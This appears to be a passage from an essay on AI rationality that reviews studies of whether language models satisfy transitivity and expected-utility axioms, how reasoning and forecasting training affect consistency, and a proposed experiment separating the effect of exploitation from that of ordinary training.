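Comparisons between small and large models can't show which part of training made the large ones more coherent, because such models usually differ in their data and later training as well as their size. Some later training may work against coherence. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions.

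More reasoning before an answer seems to help models satisfy the expected utility axioms, even though variance tends to make up a larger share of their errors when they reason more. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models from several families on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models that reasoned before answering satisfied these axioms more often.

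The clearest evidence that learning to be accurate can make a model more consistent, even without an exploiter, comes from forecasting. Andrews reports that in 2025 Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of events using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Its forecasts then left less room for arbitrage on the checks that Paleka and colleagues had designed, although the training hadn't targeted consistency. The calculations with random prices would lead us to expect this. However, correcting GPT-4o-mini's inconsistencies didn't reliably make it more accurate.

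Developers can also build an exploiter into training. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against a simulated bettor with limited computing power, and tests the idea in experiments. For the purposes of the model's training score, this bettor is an actual exploiter.

Researchers could separate the effect of exploitation from that of ordinary training by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and having a simulated trader exploit only one of them. They could then test both copies on goods the trader had never offered. If the exploited copy had lost its preference cycles only among the goods it had traded, it would be like the bird in Omohundro's story, whose ancestors had never needed to deal with a shiny bumper.
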